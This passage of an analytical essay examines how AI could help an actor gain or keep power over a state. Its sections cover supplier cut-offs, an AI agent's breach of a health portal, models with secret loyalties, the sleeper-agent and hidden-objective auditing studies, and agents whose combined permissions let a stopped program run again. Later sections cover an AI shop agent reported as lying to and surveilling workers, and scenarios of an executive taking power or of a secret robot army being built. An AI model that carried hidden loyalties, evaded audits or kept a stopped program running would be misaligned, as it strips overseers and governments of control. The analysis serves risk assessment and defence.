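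By late October 2026 SpaceX had restricted Ukraine's own service, which temporarily disrupted its use of drones. The restriction shook officials in Europe and the United States (Novelly and Demarest, 2026, *Ukraine's Starlink woes spur Europe to look for non-Musk alternatives*). Axe (2026), in *Europe*, read it as an urgent message to Europeans. Ukraine has been finding workarounds, and its NATO allies want alternatives of their own (Tucker and Lawrence, 2026, *Ukraine is finding workarounds for Starlink. Its NATO allies want their own*). Canada has signed a CA$2.3 billion contract with the satellite company Telesat, whose network could also give Ukraine a backup (Krištopaitytė, 2026, *Telesat Lightspeed could give Ukraine a Starlink backup*).

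Alternatives to SpaceX's satellite network will take years to build. SpaceX has more than 11,000 satellites, while its nearest competitor, the French company Eutelsat, has just over 600. The European Union ordered a network of about 290 satellites in December 2024 and did not expect full service until around 2030. SpaceX can cut off a region in minutes, and for several years its customers will have little protection except any older equipment they have kept.

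Even so, cutting off Starlink stopped only one manoeuvre and did not give Musk command of Ukraine's army, which later took Beryslav anyway. Structural access mostly gives its holder the power to withhold something. The holder can try to gain influence by threatening to withhold it, but each threat gives customers another reason to leave. SpaceX also has to keep the American government happy, because it depends on that government for launch licences and much of its revenue.

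### Cloud and software cut-offs

Other suppliers have used the same power, with mixed results. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, days after the European Union imposed sanctions on Nayara. The refiner lost its email and Teams accounts. It sued in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services within about a week. An American company had enforced European sanctions against an Indian company, although India had not adopted them.

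Cutting off a user's access to a system works much better when the user has no warning. In September 2025 Microsoft cut off some cloud and AI services to an Israeli military intelligence unit after The Guardian reported that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. The newspaper's first article had appeared several weeks earlier, and the unit had reportedly used that time to move the data elsewhere.

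The threat of losing access can be enough to change behaviour. In 2025 the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court lost access to his Microsoft email after the United States imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft denied that it had stopped serving the court itself. In October that year, the court said it would replace Microsoft's office software with a German alternative.

These customers needed email or storage, which they could get from other suppliers. A government that ran its tax collection or command systems on one company's AI could find it much harder to leave.

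### Breaking in and staying in control

An actor without a contract or a network of its own could try to break into critical systems. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not learn about it until September. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

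The breach shows that an AI agent can get into a real government system and that months can pass before the government knows. Someone who wanted to seize power could do a lot of preparation in three months. But access to a data portal isn't enough to run a health service, which also needs doctors to treat patients and officials to approve payments.

Intruders usually lose control once the operators respond, because they can disconnect the system, restore it from a clean copy or do the work another way. In December 2015 hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. Staff drove to the substations, switched the equipment back by hand and restored power within about six hours.

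In 2022, the criminal group Conti disabled Costa Rica's tax and customs systems and threatened to overthrow the government. The president declared a national emergency, customs officers went back to paper forms, and the main tax system was down for about two months. The attack did serious economic damage, but the government stayed in power.

Plotters who also had soldiers could benefit from even a brief failure of the army's communications, because six hours is a long time in a coup. A superhuman AI might also break back in faster than people could repair the damage. Forethought also considers an attacker that hacks the military's own autonomous weapons. The attacker would then have armed force as well as access, at least until somebody disabled the weapons.

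### Hidden loyalties

A developer might not need to break into a government's critical systems if the government had already installed the developer's AI in them. Forethought argues that such an AI could have a secret loyalty, appearing to serve the government while pursuing the interests of one person or a small group. The head of an AI company could have the company's AI systems build this loyalty into the next generation of models. Those models would then help design later ones, including some that the military eventually used.

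The argument needs four conditions:

- The AI has to be capable enough to recognise when to act and to hide its purpose until then.
- Someone has to create the loyalty without an employee noticing and reporting it, which would be easier if AI had already replaced most of the employees.
- The loyalty has to survive testing and later retraining.
- The government has to put the AI in a position where betrayal would matter.

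In 2025 Forethought said that the risk depended on AI far more advanced than the models of the time. Models have since improved greatly, so that condition is much closer to being met. The AI would also need access to critical systems, and that condition is further off, at least in the uses the Pentagon has made public. For example, a disloyal model on GenAI.mil could slant a briefing but could not order troops to move.

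Experiments on detecting hidden behaviour give some support to both sides. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and to insert weaknesses when told it was 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour, and one kind of training taught the models to hide it better. In follow-up work, Anthropic researchers could usually tell from a model's internal activity when it was about to misbehave, but they had built the hidden behaviour themselves and knew what to look for.

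*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Samuel Marks and colleagues, was a fairer test. Four teams examined a model with a hidden goal without knowing what the goal was. The three teams that could study the model's internals and training data found the goal, but the fourth, which could only talk to the model, did not.

A government that uses a model only through the developer's cloud is in much the same position as the fourth team, unless its contract gives auditors more access. Under terms like OpenAI's, the model runs in the cloud, which lets the company check what the Pentagon does with it but also makes it harder for the Pentagon to check the model. Forethought recommends audits that cover the training data and code as well as the model. Even these audits could fail if the developer's AI were much better than the auditors' tools.

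### Compute-sovereignty capture

A government could also lose control without anyone planning it. In *Compute-Sovereignty Capture*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) ask which combinations of AI agents could defeat a government's lawful order to stop a dangerous AI program. In their scenario, the agents run the data centres, and each has limited permissions for a legitimate job.

In their example, five agents handle planning, computer scheduling, cyber defence, identity checks and continuity of service. No agent can restart the program on its own from the normal starting point. But the scheduling agent can classify the program as critical and create a standby copy that the stop order does not cover. The continuity agent, whose job is to keep critical services running, can then start the copy.

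Any group that includes both agents can therefore defeat the order. Each of the other three agents may or may not belong, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 such groups. The planning, cyber defence and continuity agents can also defeat the order together by a different route, which adds two more groups, for a total of 10 out of 31 possible groups. Every step is within some agent's permissions, so checking the agents one at a time would miss the problem.

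If officials noticed the restart, they could repeat the order and stop the program, but the continuity agent could start it again. To keep it stopped, they would need to control the permission to restart it. Stricter controls, however, can also block legitimate programs from restarting after a failure.

Sahoo and Shenk use "capture" only for a worse situation, in which control has failed and no independent path remains for restoring it. A path is independent only if the agents cannot tamper with anything it relies on, including its logins, power supply, staff and provider. A government could own every computer, keep all its legal powers and still have no such path.

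The paper warns about design and does not estimate how likely capture is. Sahoo and Shenk worked out the results by hand for one invented system, with no code or experiment. Their agents follow fixed rules and cannot learn or scheme. The example shows only that a stopped program could run again, which falls short of capture. They make no claim about coups, since officials and commanders would still have to decide whom to obey.

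### Three recovery paths and two suppliers

The same reasoning applies to companies. Suppose a ministry pays pensions through a system hosted by supplier A. If the system fails, the ministry can restart it at A, switch to a standby system at supplier B, or have its staff make the payments by hand. But the staff log in to their computers through a service that A also provides.

If A refuses, the ministry loses the main system and the manual option but still has the standby. If B refuses, the ministry loses only the standby. It loses all three only if both refuse. If each has a 10% chance of refusing in a crisis, independently of the other, the chance that both refuse is 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%.

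| Arrangement | Who can block all three paths | Chance of losing all three |
|---|---|---|
| As described | A and B together | 1% |
| The standby also uses A's login service | A alone | 10% |
| Staff have their own logins and payment records | Neither, even together | 0% |
| As described, but both suppliers would obey the same foreign government | That government | Up to 10% |

The percentages are only illustrative. A small technical choice, such as which login service the standby uses, can matter as much as the number of suppliers. Two American companies may also count as one supplier if the US government can order both to stop.

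### How outsiders can judge dependence

The number of suppliers can mislead, though it is the easiest thing to check. The Pentagon's eight companies for classified networks include a chipmaker and several cloud providers, so they are not eight interchangeable sources of AI models. SpaceX supplies AI and satellite communications, so a dispute with it could affect two critical systems. An analyst should ask how many suppliers could do a particular job and what those suppliers have in common.

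The time needed to switch is harder to find out, but disputes sometimes reveal it. Around the end of February 2026, the Pentagon ordered its staff to stop using Anthropic's models. By 10 September it had moved about 90% of its classified work to other models, according to Emil Michael, the official in charge (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Michael called it a mistake to have relied on a single model. The switch was still unfinished after more than six months, even though the Pentagon had plenty of money and several willing suppliers. A sudden cut-off would have been far more disruptive, because the Pentagon could keep using the old models while it switched.

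A manual fallback works only if people still know how to use it. Analysts can look for exercises in which an agency has worked without the system for a day or more, and check whether it still employs enough trained staff. Accidental failures are even better evidence. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Most airlines recovered within a day or two, but Delta took about five days, mainly because it had trouble restoring the system that assigns crews to flights. Comparing the airlines' contracts beforehand would probably not have revealed this difference in recovery time.

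## Could superhuman AI supply the missing money and allies?

Bootstrapping means using AI to acquire the money, allies or hardware that its controller lacks. If AI were good enough at this, an actor's present assets would be a poor guide to what it could do in two years. A company with no allies in the army might soon gain several, and a small group of plotters might become rich.

### The argument from ability

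The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the best-known case for bootstrapping in *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 8*, a guide to one of its chapters for an online reading group, lists six "superpowers" that might matter to an AI trying to take control of the world:

- improving its own intelligence
- planning strategy
- manipulating people
- hacking
- researching new technology
- earning money

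An AI that had only some of these could use them to get the rest. One that was very good at AI research, for example, could give itself social skills and then use them to win supporters.

Bostrom defines a superpower as an AI ability that substantially exceeds that of the rest of civilisation combined, whereas superhuman AI in the usual sense only has to outperform the best human experts. An AI with a superpower for earning money could out-earn everyone else put together, so it would not be short of funds. The dispute is over whether its controller could get that far before other people stopped it.

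Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) that large numbers could make up for a lack of superpowers. He assumed an AI that can do whatever a person working remotely can do. If training it takes 10³⁰ calculations and running one copy takes 10¹⁴ a second, the computing used for training could instead pay for:

10³⁰ / 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds of work, or about 300 million years

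Karnofsky therefore estimates that the developer could run about 300 million copies for a year, equal to roughly 6% of the world's working-age population. He based this on rough guesses about a model built around 2036. He thinks the copies could earn money, rent more computers and recruit human allies to hold property for them.

Bostrom and Karnofsky were mainly worried about AI that acts against everyone, including its developer. AI that works for a particular person is more vulnerable in one way, because the police can arrest that person and a court can freeze his accounts, even if nobody can find every copy of the AI.

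### Three ways to get money

| Source | Size of the pool | What competition does | Who can freeze the proceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawful earning | Roughly $60 trillion a year in income from work worldwide | Prices fall as rivals catch up | Banks, payment firms, courts |
| Investment | Huge, but each strategy can absorb only so much | Other traders remove the opportunity | Brokers, exchanges, regulators |
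| Theft | Up to several billion dollars in one known attack | Targets improve their defences, also with AI | Banks, often quickly; cryptocurrency exchanges, less reliably |

One percent of the world's income from work would be $600 billion a year, nearly twice China's military spending. But 300 million AI workers would earn high wages only while they were scarce. Once rivals offered similar workers, their price would fall towards the cost of the computing they use, and customers would keep most of the gain.

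AI companies already earn tens of billions of dollars by selling AI to firms that have their own customers, premises and licences. AI agents that run businesses have done much worse. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI in real businesses, published the results of its *Make Me a Million-Bench* in December 2026. Three leading models each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece and no human help, and all 15 businesses lost money (Faisal, 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first with an average loss of $89 per business. It sold nothing and spent little on advertising. A business selling funeral programmes made two sales and lost $503.

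Most new businesses run by people would also lose money in their first 77 hours, and the rules banned unsolicited sales messages. Longer trials have had mixed results. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) describes a shop that had no customers and was losing money fast several months after it opened. *Теперь ИИ-агентам доверили самим вести бизнес* (Darth Sahara, 2026) reports that other projects on Andon Labs' platform for AI-run companies were also losing money in September. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) gives a much more favorable account of an AI-run café in Stockholm after its first two weeks, though a busy café can still lose money.

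Earlier agents were also easy to cheat. Wall Street Journal reporters talked an AI-run vending machine into giving away its entire stock, according to Slashdot. At Anthropic's office, employees goaded an AI shopkeeper into selling them tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. A superhuman AI would presumably not fall for this, so these failures are weak evidence about what it could earn.

Trading needs no shop or staff, but high returns are hard to sustain with larger sums. Renaissance Technologies' Medallion fund, in the US, earned about 66% a year before fees from 1988 to 2018, probably the best long record of any fund. Its managers kept it to around $10 billion and paid out the profits, because larger trades push prices against the trader. Even if $1 billion could keep growing at 66% a year, it would take nearly nine years to match what Anthropic raised in one share sale.

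A superhuman trader might grow faster until its profits attracted attention. One participant in the *Superintelligence 8* discussion argued that the world would shut down its stock markets rather than let a single actor dominate them. Regulators already take the less extreme step of barring individual firms. In July 2025 India's market regulator barred the American trading firm Jane Street and ordered it to hand over about $567 million in allegedly unlawful gains. Jane Street denied manipulating the market. The regulator let it resume trading later that month, after it deposited the money.

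### What the Binance theft could buy

In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI blamed North Korea, The Record reported in November. Binance said after its own investigation that the hackers had prepared for months, including by holding sham job interviews and hijacking one of its AI tools, Futurism reported. The security executive Ori Segal argued in The Jerusalem Post that the AI tool was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI.

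The stolen money would cover less than a month of British military spending, or about five months of Anthropic's computing contract with SpaceX. A large AI company can raise far more by selling shares, and would risk its whole business by stealing. The money would matter much more to a small group that could not raise funds openly.

A small group would lack the protection that North Korea gives its hackers, though. The North Korean state also has years of experience in turning stolen cryptocurrency into usable money. Plotters in a country with working courts would have investigators looking for them while they spent the proceeds on things that leave records, such as staff and data centres.

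How much of a theft others can stop depends on where the money is. In 2016 hackers sent orders to move nearly $1 billion out of the Bangladesh central bank's account at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which blocked about $850 million. Cryptocurrency thefts are harder to stop. Two months after hackers took about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit in 2025, its chief executive said that only about 4% had been frozen, although more than two-thirds could still be traced.

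A superhuman hacker could probably steal more than $6.3 billion. But a theft large enough to pay for an army might cause a financial panic, and banks or governments could refuse to accept the stolen money. In 2016, most users of the cryptocurrency Ethereum agreed to rewrite its records to undo a theft of about $50 million.

### Hired, persuaded and unwitting helpers

AI agents have already hired people. Fortune (2026) reports that Luna, the agent that runs Andon Labs' San Francisco shop, hired two full-time workers, but Andon Labs is their legal employer and guarantees their pay. PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI* reports that Luna also claimed to have signed the shop's lease, which legally required a human notary. Luna tried to hire a painter in Afghanistan after making a mistake with a website's list of countries. OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes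 Erroneous Decisions* (2026) records Luna's conduct as an incident that harmed workers' rights.

So AI can find and manage staff, but a person or company still has to employ them. That employer can refuse to continue, and the authorities know whom to question. Armed staff would also be expensive. At $100,000 each for pay and equipment, the Binance money would support 63,000 people for a year, less than 1% of the 6.8 million that Quinlivan's rule implies would be needed to control a hostile United States. The money from Anthropic's share sale would support about 813,000.

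A superhuman recruiter might be better at choosing people who keep quiet. If better selection cut each participant's chance of talking from 2% to 0.2%, a plot of 80 people would stay secret about 85% of the time instead of 20%. A plot of 1,000 people would still stay secret only about 14% of the time.

Persuaded helpers act because they believe in the cause or expect it to win. Conversations with AI can shift people's opinions by several points on average, but a plot needs particular people, such as a general, to risk prison. Nobody has tested whether AI can persuade people to do this. If Singh is right about coups, convincing the general that his colleagues were about to change sides would be more useful than changing his politics. He could phone them to check, but that would not help if they were as unsure as he was.

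Some helpers don't know whom they are working for. In October 2026 OpenAI said it had banned accounts behind Russian and Iranian influence campaigns, The Record reported. By OpenAI's account, the Russian operators ran a front research centre in Latin America whose local staff apparently didn't know who was behind it. The operators used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents, and some of their claims spread far enough to draw official denials. The Iranian operators used seven fake journalist identities to get nearly 100 articles published or republished in about a dozen outlets. Their AI-written comments on social media seem to have attracted little attention.

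People who don't know the purpose of their work, like the drone crews in South Korea, have no reason to refuse it. Hiding the purpose works only while each task looks ordinary. A researcher can write a report for a front organisation without suspecting anything, but a soldier ordered to arrest members of parliament will know what is going on.

### A chief executive with the best advisers

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a scenario in October 2025 in which unwitting helpers hand over most of a country. Alex Kastner's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* is about the chief executive of a fictional company called OpenBrain, who secretly makes its AI loyal to him. The government, the armed forces and the public come to rely on that AI for advice and software. He gains the following assets without building any of them himself:

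| Asset | Who supplies it |
|---|---|
| Rival companies' computing power | The president, who merges their AI projects into OpenBrain's |
| Influence over weapons | The Pentagon, which asks OpenBrain's AI to develop autonomous weapon systems |
| Public admiration | Social media companies that let the AI run or write their algorithms |
| An official post | A president with close ties to him, elected in 2028 |
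| Loyal people in government | The same administration, as he gradually replaces its advisers |
| Acceptance abroad | Foreign governments, in return for technology and resources |

By the end, the chief executive makes the decisions, though the president still has the title. The state keeps its army, taxes and legitimacy, but the executive has gained influence, without hiring soldiers or staging a coup, over the people who direct them. Every supplier in the table could have refused, but none knew whom the AI was serving.

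The scenario needs a chief executive who wants this kind of power, and it makes three other assumptions:

- Developers have solved alignment, meaning that an AI ends up with the goals they intend.
- Other people cannot reliably check what those goals are, so nobody detects the plan.
- One company has a commanding lead.

The lead in the story is three to six months. A lead of that length would be more valuable than it is today, because the scenario assumes that AI has greatly sped up AI research.

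The AI Futures Project admits that the first two assumptions are in tension. If nobody can tell what goals an AI has, the chief executive can't be sure it is loyal to him. An AI that was using him and meant to discard him later would look the same as a loyal one. The group hopes this uncertainty will deter anyone tempted to attempt such a takeover. It also thinks a takeover of this kind is less likely if alignment proves so hard that the government has to coordinate a slowdown, because officials would then probably be watching the companies closely.

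Members of the group put the chance that a chief executive uses AI to become dictator at between 2% and 20% if AI itself does not take over. Assuming a 30% chance of an AI takeover, the overall chance would be 0.7 times as large, or 1.4% to 14%. The group calls these figures guesses, and they would be higher if they included small groups as well as individuals.

Sceptical readers of the scenario have accepted the premise of secret loyalty but doubted that it would lead to political power. They think slightly biased news feeds and a little sabotage of rivals would be unlikely to multiply the chief executive's odds by more than about ten, because many ambitious people are already pushing hard in other directions, and the losers would notice any manipulation strong enough to overcome them. A tenfold increase in the odds would raise a 0.1% chance to about 1%, but a 5% chance to about 34%. This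 argument is therefore much more reassuring about an obscure executive than about one who is already famous and has influence with the president.

Velez and colleagues' covert chatbot had weak results, which support the sceptics' view of present AI. But the scenario's AI is far better at politics than any person, and millions of copies advise officials whose wishes it knows in detail. Some of the sceptics agree that such an AI would probably succeed.

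### Capability is not yet power

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor dispute the inference that a more capable AI would gain control. In their view, the important property of an AI is its power, which they define as "the ability to modify one's environment". In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they argue that many limits on an AI's power lie outside the system, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design. For example, a bank that requires a human signature will still require one if the AI becomes more intelligent. *Superintelligence 8* quotes a related point from the computer scientist Ernest Davis's review of Bostrom's book. Bostrom expected the relation between AI and people to resemble that between people and mice, and Davis asked whether it might be more like that between an elephant and a mouse.

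AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that institutions may not resist AI for long, because the most eager users set the pace of adoption. It cites a survey in which 51% of government employees used AI daily or several times a week. According to the Carnegie Endowment's summary, Kapoor argues that even capable systems need human and institutional choices before they have real-world power. But AI use within government is a serious problem for the objection, because if the people making those choices ask an AI what to do, the choices are no longer a fully independent limit on AI.

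Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The AI Futures Project sees no reason why human performance should be the limit, and notes that the best human forecasts have improved several times since the 1980s. AI has since beaten elite debaters at changing opinions on policy. That result doesn't settle the prediction about persuasion, because people can usually change their minds about a policy without giving anything up.

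Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, takes a position between the two camps in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He asks how much extra intelligence helps when something else is scarce. Hiring more pilots, for example, does little for an air force that has run out of planes. His essay is about medicine, poverty and other peaceful uses of AI, but the five limits he lists on what intelligence can achieve also apply to gaining money and allies.

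| Amodei's limit | How it restricts money and allies | If AI is far above human level |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Customers and officials take time to trust a newcomer | Weakens somewhat, since better plans need fewer attempts |
| Need for data | The AI may not know what a general privately wants | Weakens a lot if he confides in an AI |
| Intrinsic complexity | Markets and coups depend on what thousands of people expect of each other | Weakens little |
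| Constraints from humans | Banks, courts and employees can refuse | Weakens if AI can persuade or replace them |
| Physical laws | Matter little for money, more for factories | Does not weaken |

Amodei expects these factors to heavily limit what intelligence can do at first, but he expects AI to find ways around many of them over time. The initial delay matters for bootstrapping because an actor that needs years to win over banks and officials is exposed to all of them in the meantime, even if the AI could eventually manage without them.

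The poor business results of today's agents are the objection most likely to disappear as AI improves. Competition would remain, because a rival with equally good AI can undercut the actor's prices, trade against it and warn the minister the actor is trying to win over. An actor's potential gains therefore depend on its lead as well as its AI's capability. To earn Britain's annual military budget during a six-month lead, a company would need annualized revenue of about $164 billion, roughly two and a half times Anthropic's present rate, and could spend none of it on chips.

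## Could superhuman AI supply the missing hardware?

A company that earned Britain's military budget in six months would still have to turn the money into machines. That normally takes years and involves many people, some of whom would talk. Forethought argues that AI could remove both obstacles, so that a small group could build an army before anyone else knew about it. Unlike the other routes to a coup with military AI that Forethought describes, this one does not depend on a state first putting such AI into its own armed forces.

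### The secret build-up

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar estimate that a leading AI project could run 1 billion to 10 billion copies of a future AI system by 2030, assuming each copy needs no more computation than a human brain. Each copy would work about five times as many hours as a person, so together they would equal 5 billion to 50 billion workers. Such a project could do more weapons research in months than the rest of the world does in a decade.

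Robots would then do the manufacturing. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to own and run, which could fall below $1 with mass production. If AI designed the weapons and robots made them, no employee would have to know about them.

A head of state or senior officer might misuse the military's purchasing system to build a personal guard. The head of an AI company might instead build a vast civilian industry and convert it to weapons only when challenged. In Forethought's fictional example, a company raises trillions of dollars and fills its factories with general-purpose robots. When the government tries to break up the company, the chief executive orders the robots to make an army of tiny drones, which overpower key officials and patrol the capital.

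The company in this story hides very little, since anyone can see its factories. The chief executive may not think of a coup until the government acts, in which case no inspector could have found a plan beforehand.

Both versions need most of the following to be true:

1. AI outperforms the best human experts at designing weapons.
2. Robots can do all the manufacturing, including repairs and supply.
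3. The actor has enough factories and materials, or can get them quickly.
4. Nobody else has similar AI in time to respond.
5. Outsiders don't notice the weapons, or don't act on what they notice.
6. The weapons work the first time and are enough to defeat or disable the state.

If each independently had a 70% chance of being true, all six would hold about 12% of the time. But they aren't independent, because an AI good enough to satisfy the first would also help with the second and third. Multiplying the probabilities could therefore understate the real chance.

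### The industrial explosion

The third premise is the hardest to believe, because AI companies own so little industry today. Davidson and Hadshar answer this in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025). A country can build a second car factory today, but it can't manufacture the people to staff it. Once robots can run factories that make more robots, production can feed on itself. They describe three stages:

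| Stage | What changes | Estimated speed | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI directs human workers | People follow expert instructions from AI | Perhaps ten times today's output within a few years | Productivity gains from better organisation |
| Robots build robots | Machines replace human physical labour | Stock doubles about once a year | Current physical technology |
| Much smaller machines | Machines assemble products at a tiny scale | Doubles in days or weeks | Past learning in industry, and the speed at which living things multiply |

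Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill discuss the case for weekly doublings, and the limits natural resources would impose, in Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*. They also consider whether an authoritarian state could lose the race to build the best AI but still win the race to build up industry.

The reason for expecting doublings to speed up is the experience curve: in many industries, costs fall by a roughly constant percentage each time total production doubles. Suppose the first doubling takes a year and each later one takes 20% less time than the one before. Seven doublings then take:

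1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.51 + 0.41 + 0.33 + 0.26 = 3.95 years

With no speed-up, the doublings would take seven years. If the pattern continued forever, any number of doublings would fit into five years, which is why the word "explosion" makes sense. But the pattern isn't guaranteed, because experience curves usually describe cost, and a cheaper robot may take just as long to make.

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) uses official statistics to estimate that an automated economy could double in size every year. The US government publishes tables of what each industry buys from every other, and of the equipment and buildings each one uses. Binder took the 2017 tables, which cover 402 industries, replaced the workers with robots and chips, and calculated the fastest rate at which the whole system could expand.

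A version with only one industry shows how the calculation works:

growth rate = share of output reinvested / value of equipment needed per dollar of yearly output

If producing a dollar of output a year takes $1.20 of equipment and the economy reinvests everything left after repairs, it grows at 83% a year and doubles in about 10 months. If it reinvests half, it doubles in 20 months. The $1.20 is illustrative, but Binder also finds a doubling time of 20 months for an economy that reinvests half its output. People today consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment.

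Even a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips would barely change Binder's estimate. Allowing for construction time lengthens the doubling time, but it stays well under two years. The estimate also doesn't depend on new inventions. If a few tasks still required people, workers freed from other tasks could do them for a while. For example, if people had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before labour ran short.

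The yearly rate applies only after the economy has reorganised around making machines. In Binder's model of the transition, total output takes several years to double. Electricity generation takes about four years to double and two more to double again. Robot production rises from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years.

These results are stronger evidence that a country could build the hardware openly than that a plotter could build it in secret. The economy Binder describes doubles because its steelworks, power stations and chip plants double together. A company that owned only the robot factory would soon run out of parts unless its suppliers grew as fast as it did, and those suppliers would know something unusual was happening.

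### How many doublings a force needs

The number of doublings needed is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the target to the starting stock. IDC's counts for 2025 and the first half of 2026 add up to about 43,000 humanoids. Quinlivan's rule gives a target of 6.8 million personnel for a hostile United States. Reaching that from 43,000 would require 158-fold growth, or 7.3 doublings. Starting from 50,000 would take 7.1 doublings.

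No single actor owns all 43,000, so the table also shows a group that starts with 1,000. The smaller targets are 680,000, for a country where only a tenth of the population lives in places that resist, and 5,000, roughly the size of the few battalions that have been enough for some coups.

| Robots at start | Target | Doublings | At one a year | At one a quarter | At one a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
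| 43,000 | 6.8 million | 7.3 | 7.3 years | 22 months | 7 months |
| 43,000 | 680,000 | 4.0 | 4 years | 12 months | 4 months |
| 1,000 | 6.8 million | 12.7 | 12.7 years | 38 months | 13 months |
| 1,000 | 680,000 | 9.4 | 9.4 years | 28 months | 9 months |
| 1,000 | 5,000 | 2.3 | 2.3 years | 7 months | 2 months |

How long it takes to build a robot force depends as much on the size of the force as on the rate of growth. If the number of robots doubles every year, a force large enough to police the United States is still years away for anyone, while a force of a few thousand needs little growth. The obstacle for a small force is quality, because today's humanoids can't fight like soldiers. If only a tenth of the 43,000 could do useful security work, the first two rows would each need 3.3 more doublings.

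Past wars give some idea of which columns are realistic. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, collected cases in which demand for a complex product suddenly jumped. In the Second World War, American fighter production grew 2.8-fold a year, doubling every eight months. Tank production grew about 4.5-fold a year and synthetic rubber production 4.65-fold, both doubling every five to six months. Even so, building the rubber industry from almost nothing took four years of urgent government effort.

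Doubling every quarter means growing 16-fold in a year, more than three times the growth of the rubber industry, and doubling every month means growing about 4,100-fold. Wartime governments relied on human workers and could not copy their best engineers, so their record does not set an upper limit for AI. But nobody has come close to doubling production of a complicated machine every month, and the argument that AI could do so relies mostly on technology that doesn't exist yet.

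### What money and intelligence cannot hurry

The nearest bottleneck for humanoid production is a gear called a reducer, which lets a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. Each humanoid needs 20 to 40 reducers. Denain and Rivière calculate that the world could build about 500,000 humanoids a year if every suitable reducer now made went into them. That is ten times the rate of the first half of 2026, so production could double a little over three times before reaching the limit. Humanoids with more dexterous hands would each need more reducers, which would lower the limit.

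Gear makers can expand because reducers don't need the extreme precision or clean rooms of chip plants. If demand surged at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think the world could clearly make 1.5 million to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 million to 10 million. They assume humans do the engineering and management, and they mostly ignore robots that build robots, so production could be higher with superhuman AI.

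A new factory takes at least six to nine months to build in China and usually two years or more in the West. Converting an existing car plant is faster in the West, where Ford switched a Kentucky plant to electric vehicles in eight to ten months. AI could produce the drawings within hours, but the concrete would still need time to harden and suppliers would still have to deliver the machine tools.

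Chip plants take even longer. TSMC began building its first Arizona plant in 2021 and reached volume production at the end of 2024. New mines can take more than a decade, although much of that time is spent on exploration and permits. Binder points out that mining is only about 1% of output, so even much more expensive minerals would hardly slow the growth of an automated economy. That addresses cost, but a plotter who needed a mine next year would still not have enough time to open one, though a force of a few thousand robots would not require a new mine.

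Some tests also take a long time to run. To test directly whether a robot hand lasts 2,000 hours, an engineer has to run one for 2,000 hours, which is 83 days without a break. Testing a thousand hands at once gives better statistics but doesn't shorten the test. Engineers can make parts wear out faster by running them hot or overloaded, and a superhuman AI would probably learn more from each test. It might predict most failures by simulation, but it could not know which ones it had missed.

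Combat is the hardest kind of testing to replace. Drone makers in Ukraine constantly change their designs because Russian jamming keeps changing. A secret army could not practise against a real enemy before the coup without revealing itself.

People also dispute whether AI can run all this machinery. Binder argues that any AI able to do every remote job could also control robots, because people have handled radioactive material and done surgery through remote-controlled machines for decades. On this view, a lack of intelligence has limited robots more than poor hardware has. That inference is reasonable for a future AI, but Binder says current systems are not close to that level. They still have trouble seeing where things are, as the tests of visual perception showed.

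### Would anyone notice?

How visible a build-up is depends mostly on its size. Denain and Rivière estimate that a humanoid factory can make about 0.09 robots a year per square foot, close to the figure for cars. Scaling their other estimates in the same way gives the following comparison:

| | 5,000 humanoids a year | 1 million humanoids a year |
|---|---|---|
| Factory floor | About 56,000 square feet, roughly an American football field | About 11 million square feet, or one square kilometre |
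| Planetary reducers, one of the main types | 30,000, or 1% of world output | 6 million, twice world output |
| Factory staff, if people do the work | Dozens | 4,000 to 12,000 |

A factory that makes a million humanoids a year could not escape notice, both because of its size and because its owner would have to buy up the world's supply of an essential gear and wait for the gear's makers to expand. The smaller factory could fit inside an ordinary warehouse, and its orders would look like those of many other robotics firms.

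Commercial satellite images can reveal construction that even a powerful state has not announced. In 2021 researchers at the Middlebury Institute in California used them to find about 120 missile silos that China was building in the desert near Yumen. Silos are easy to recognise from above, but a robot factory looks like any other factory. Satellite images can show that a company is growing quickly, but seldom what it makes.

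Customs records of magnets and motors show less about a country that makes its own parts, so China is harder to monitor than the United States.

Electricity use is difficult to hide for long when production keeps doubling. If factories that draw 50 megawatts doubled their demand every quarter, they would need 6,400 megawatts after 21 months, more than New York City uses on average. The grid operator and the suppliers of the new power stations would have to know.

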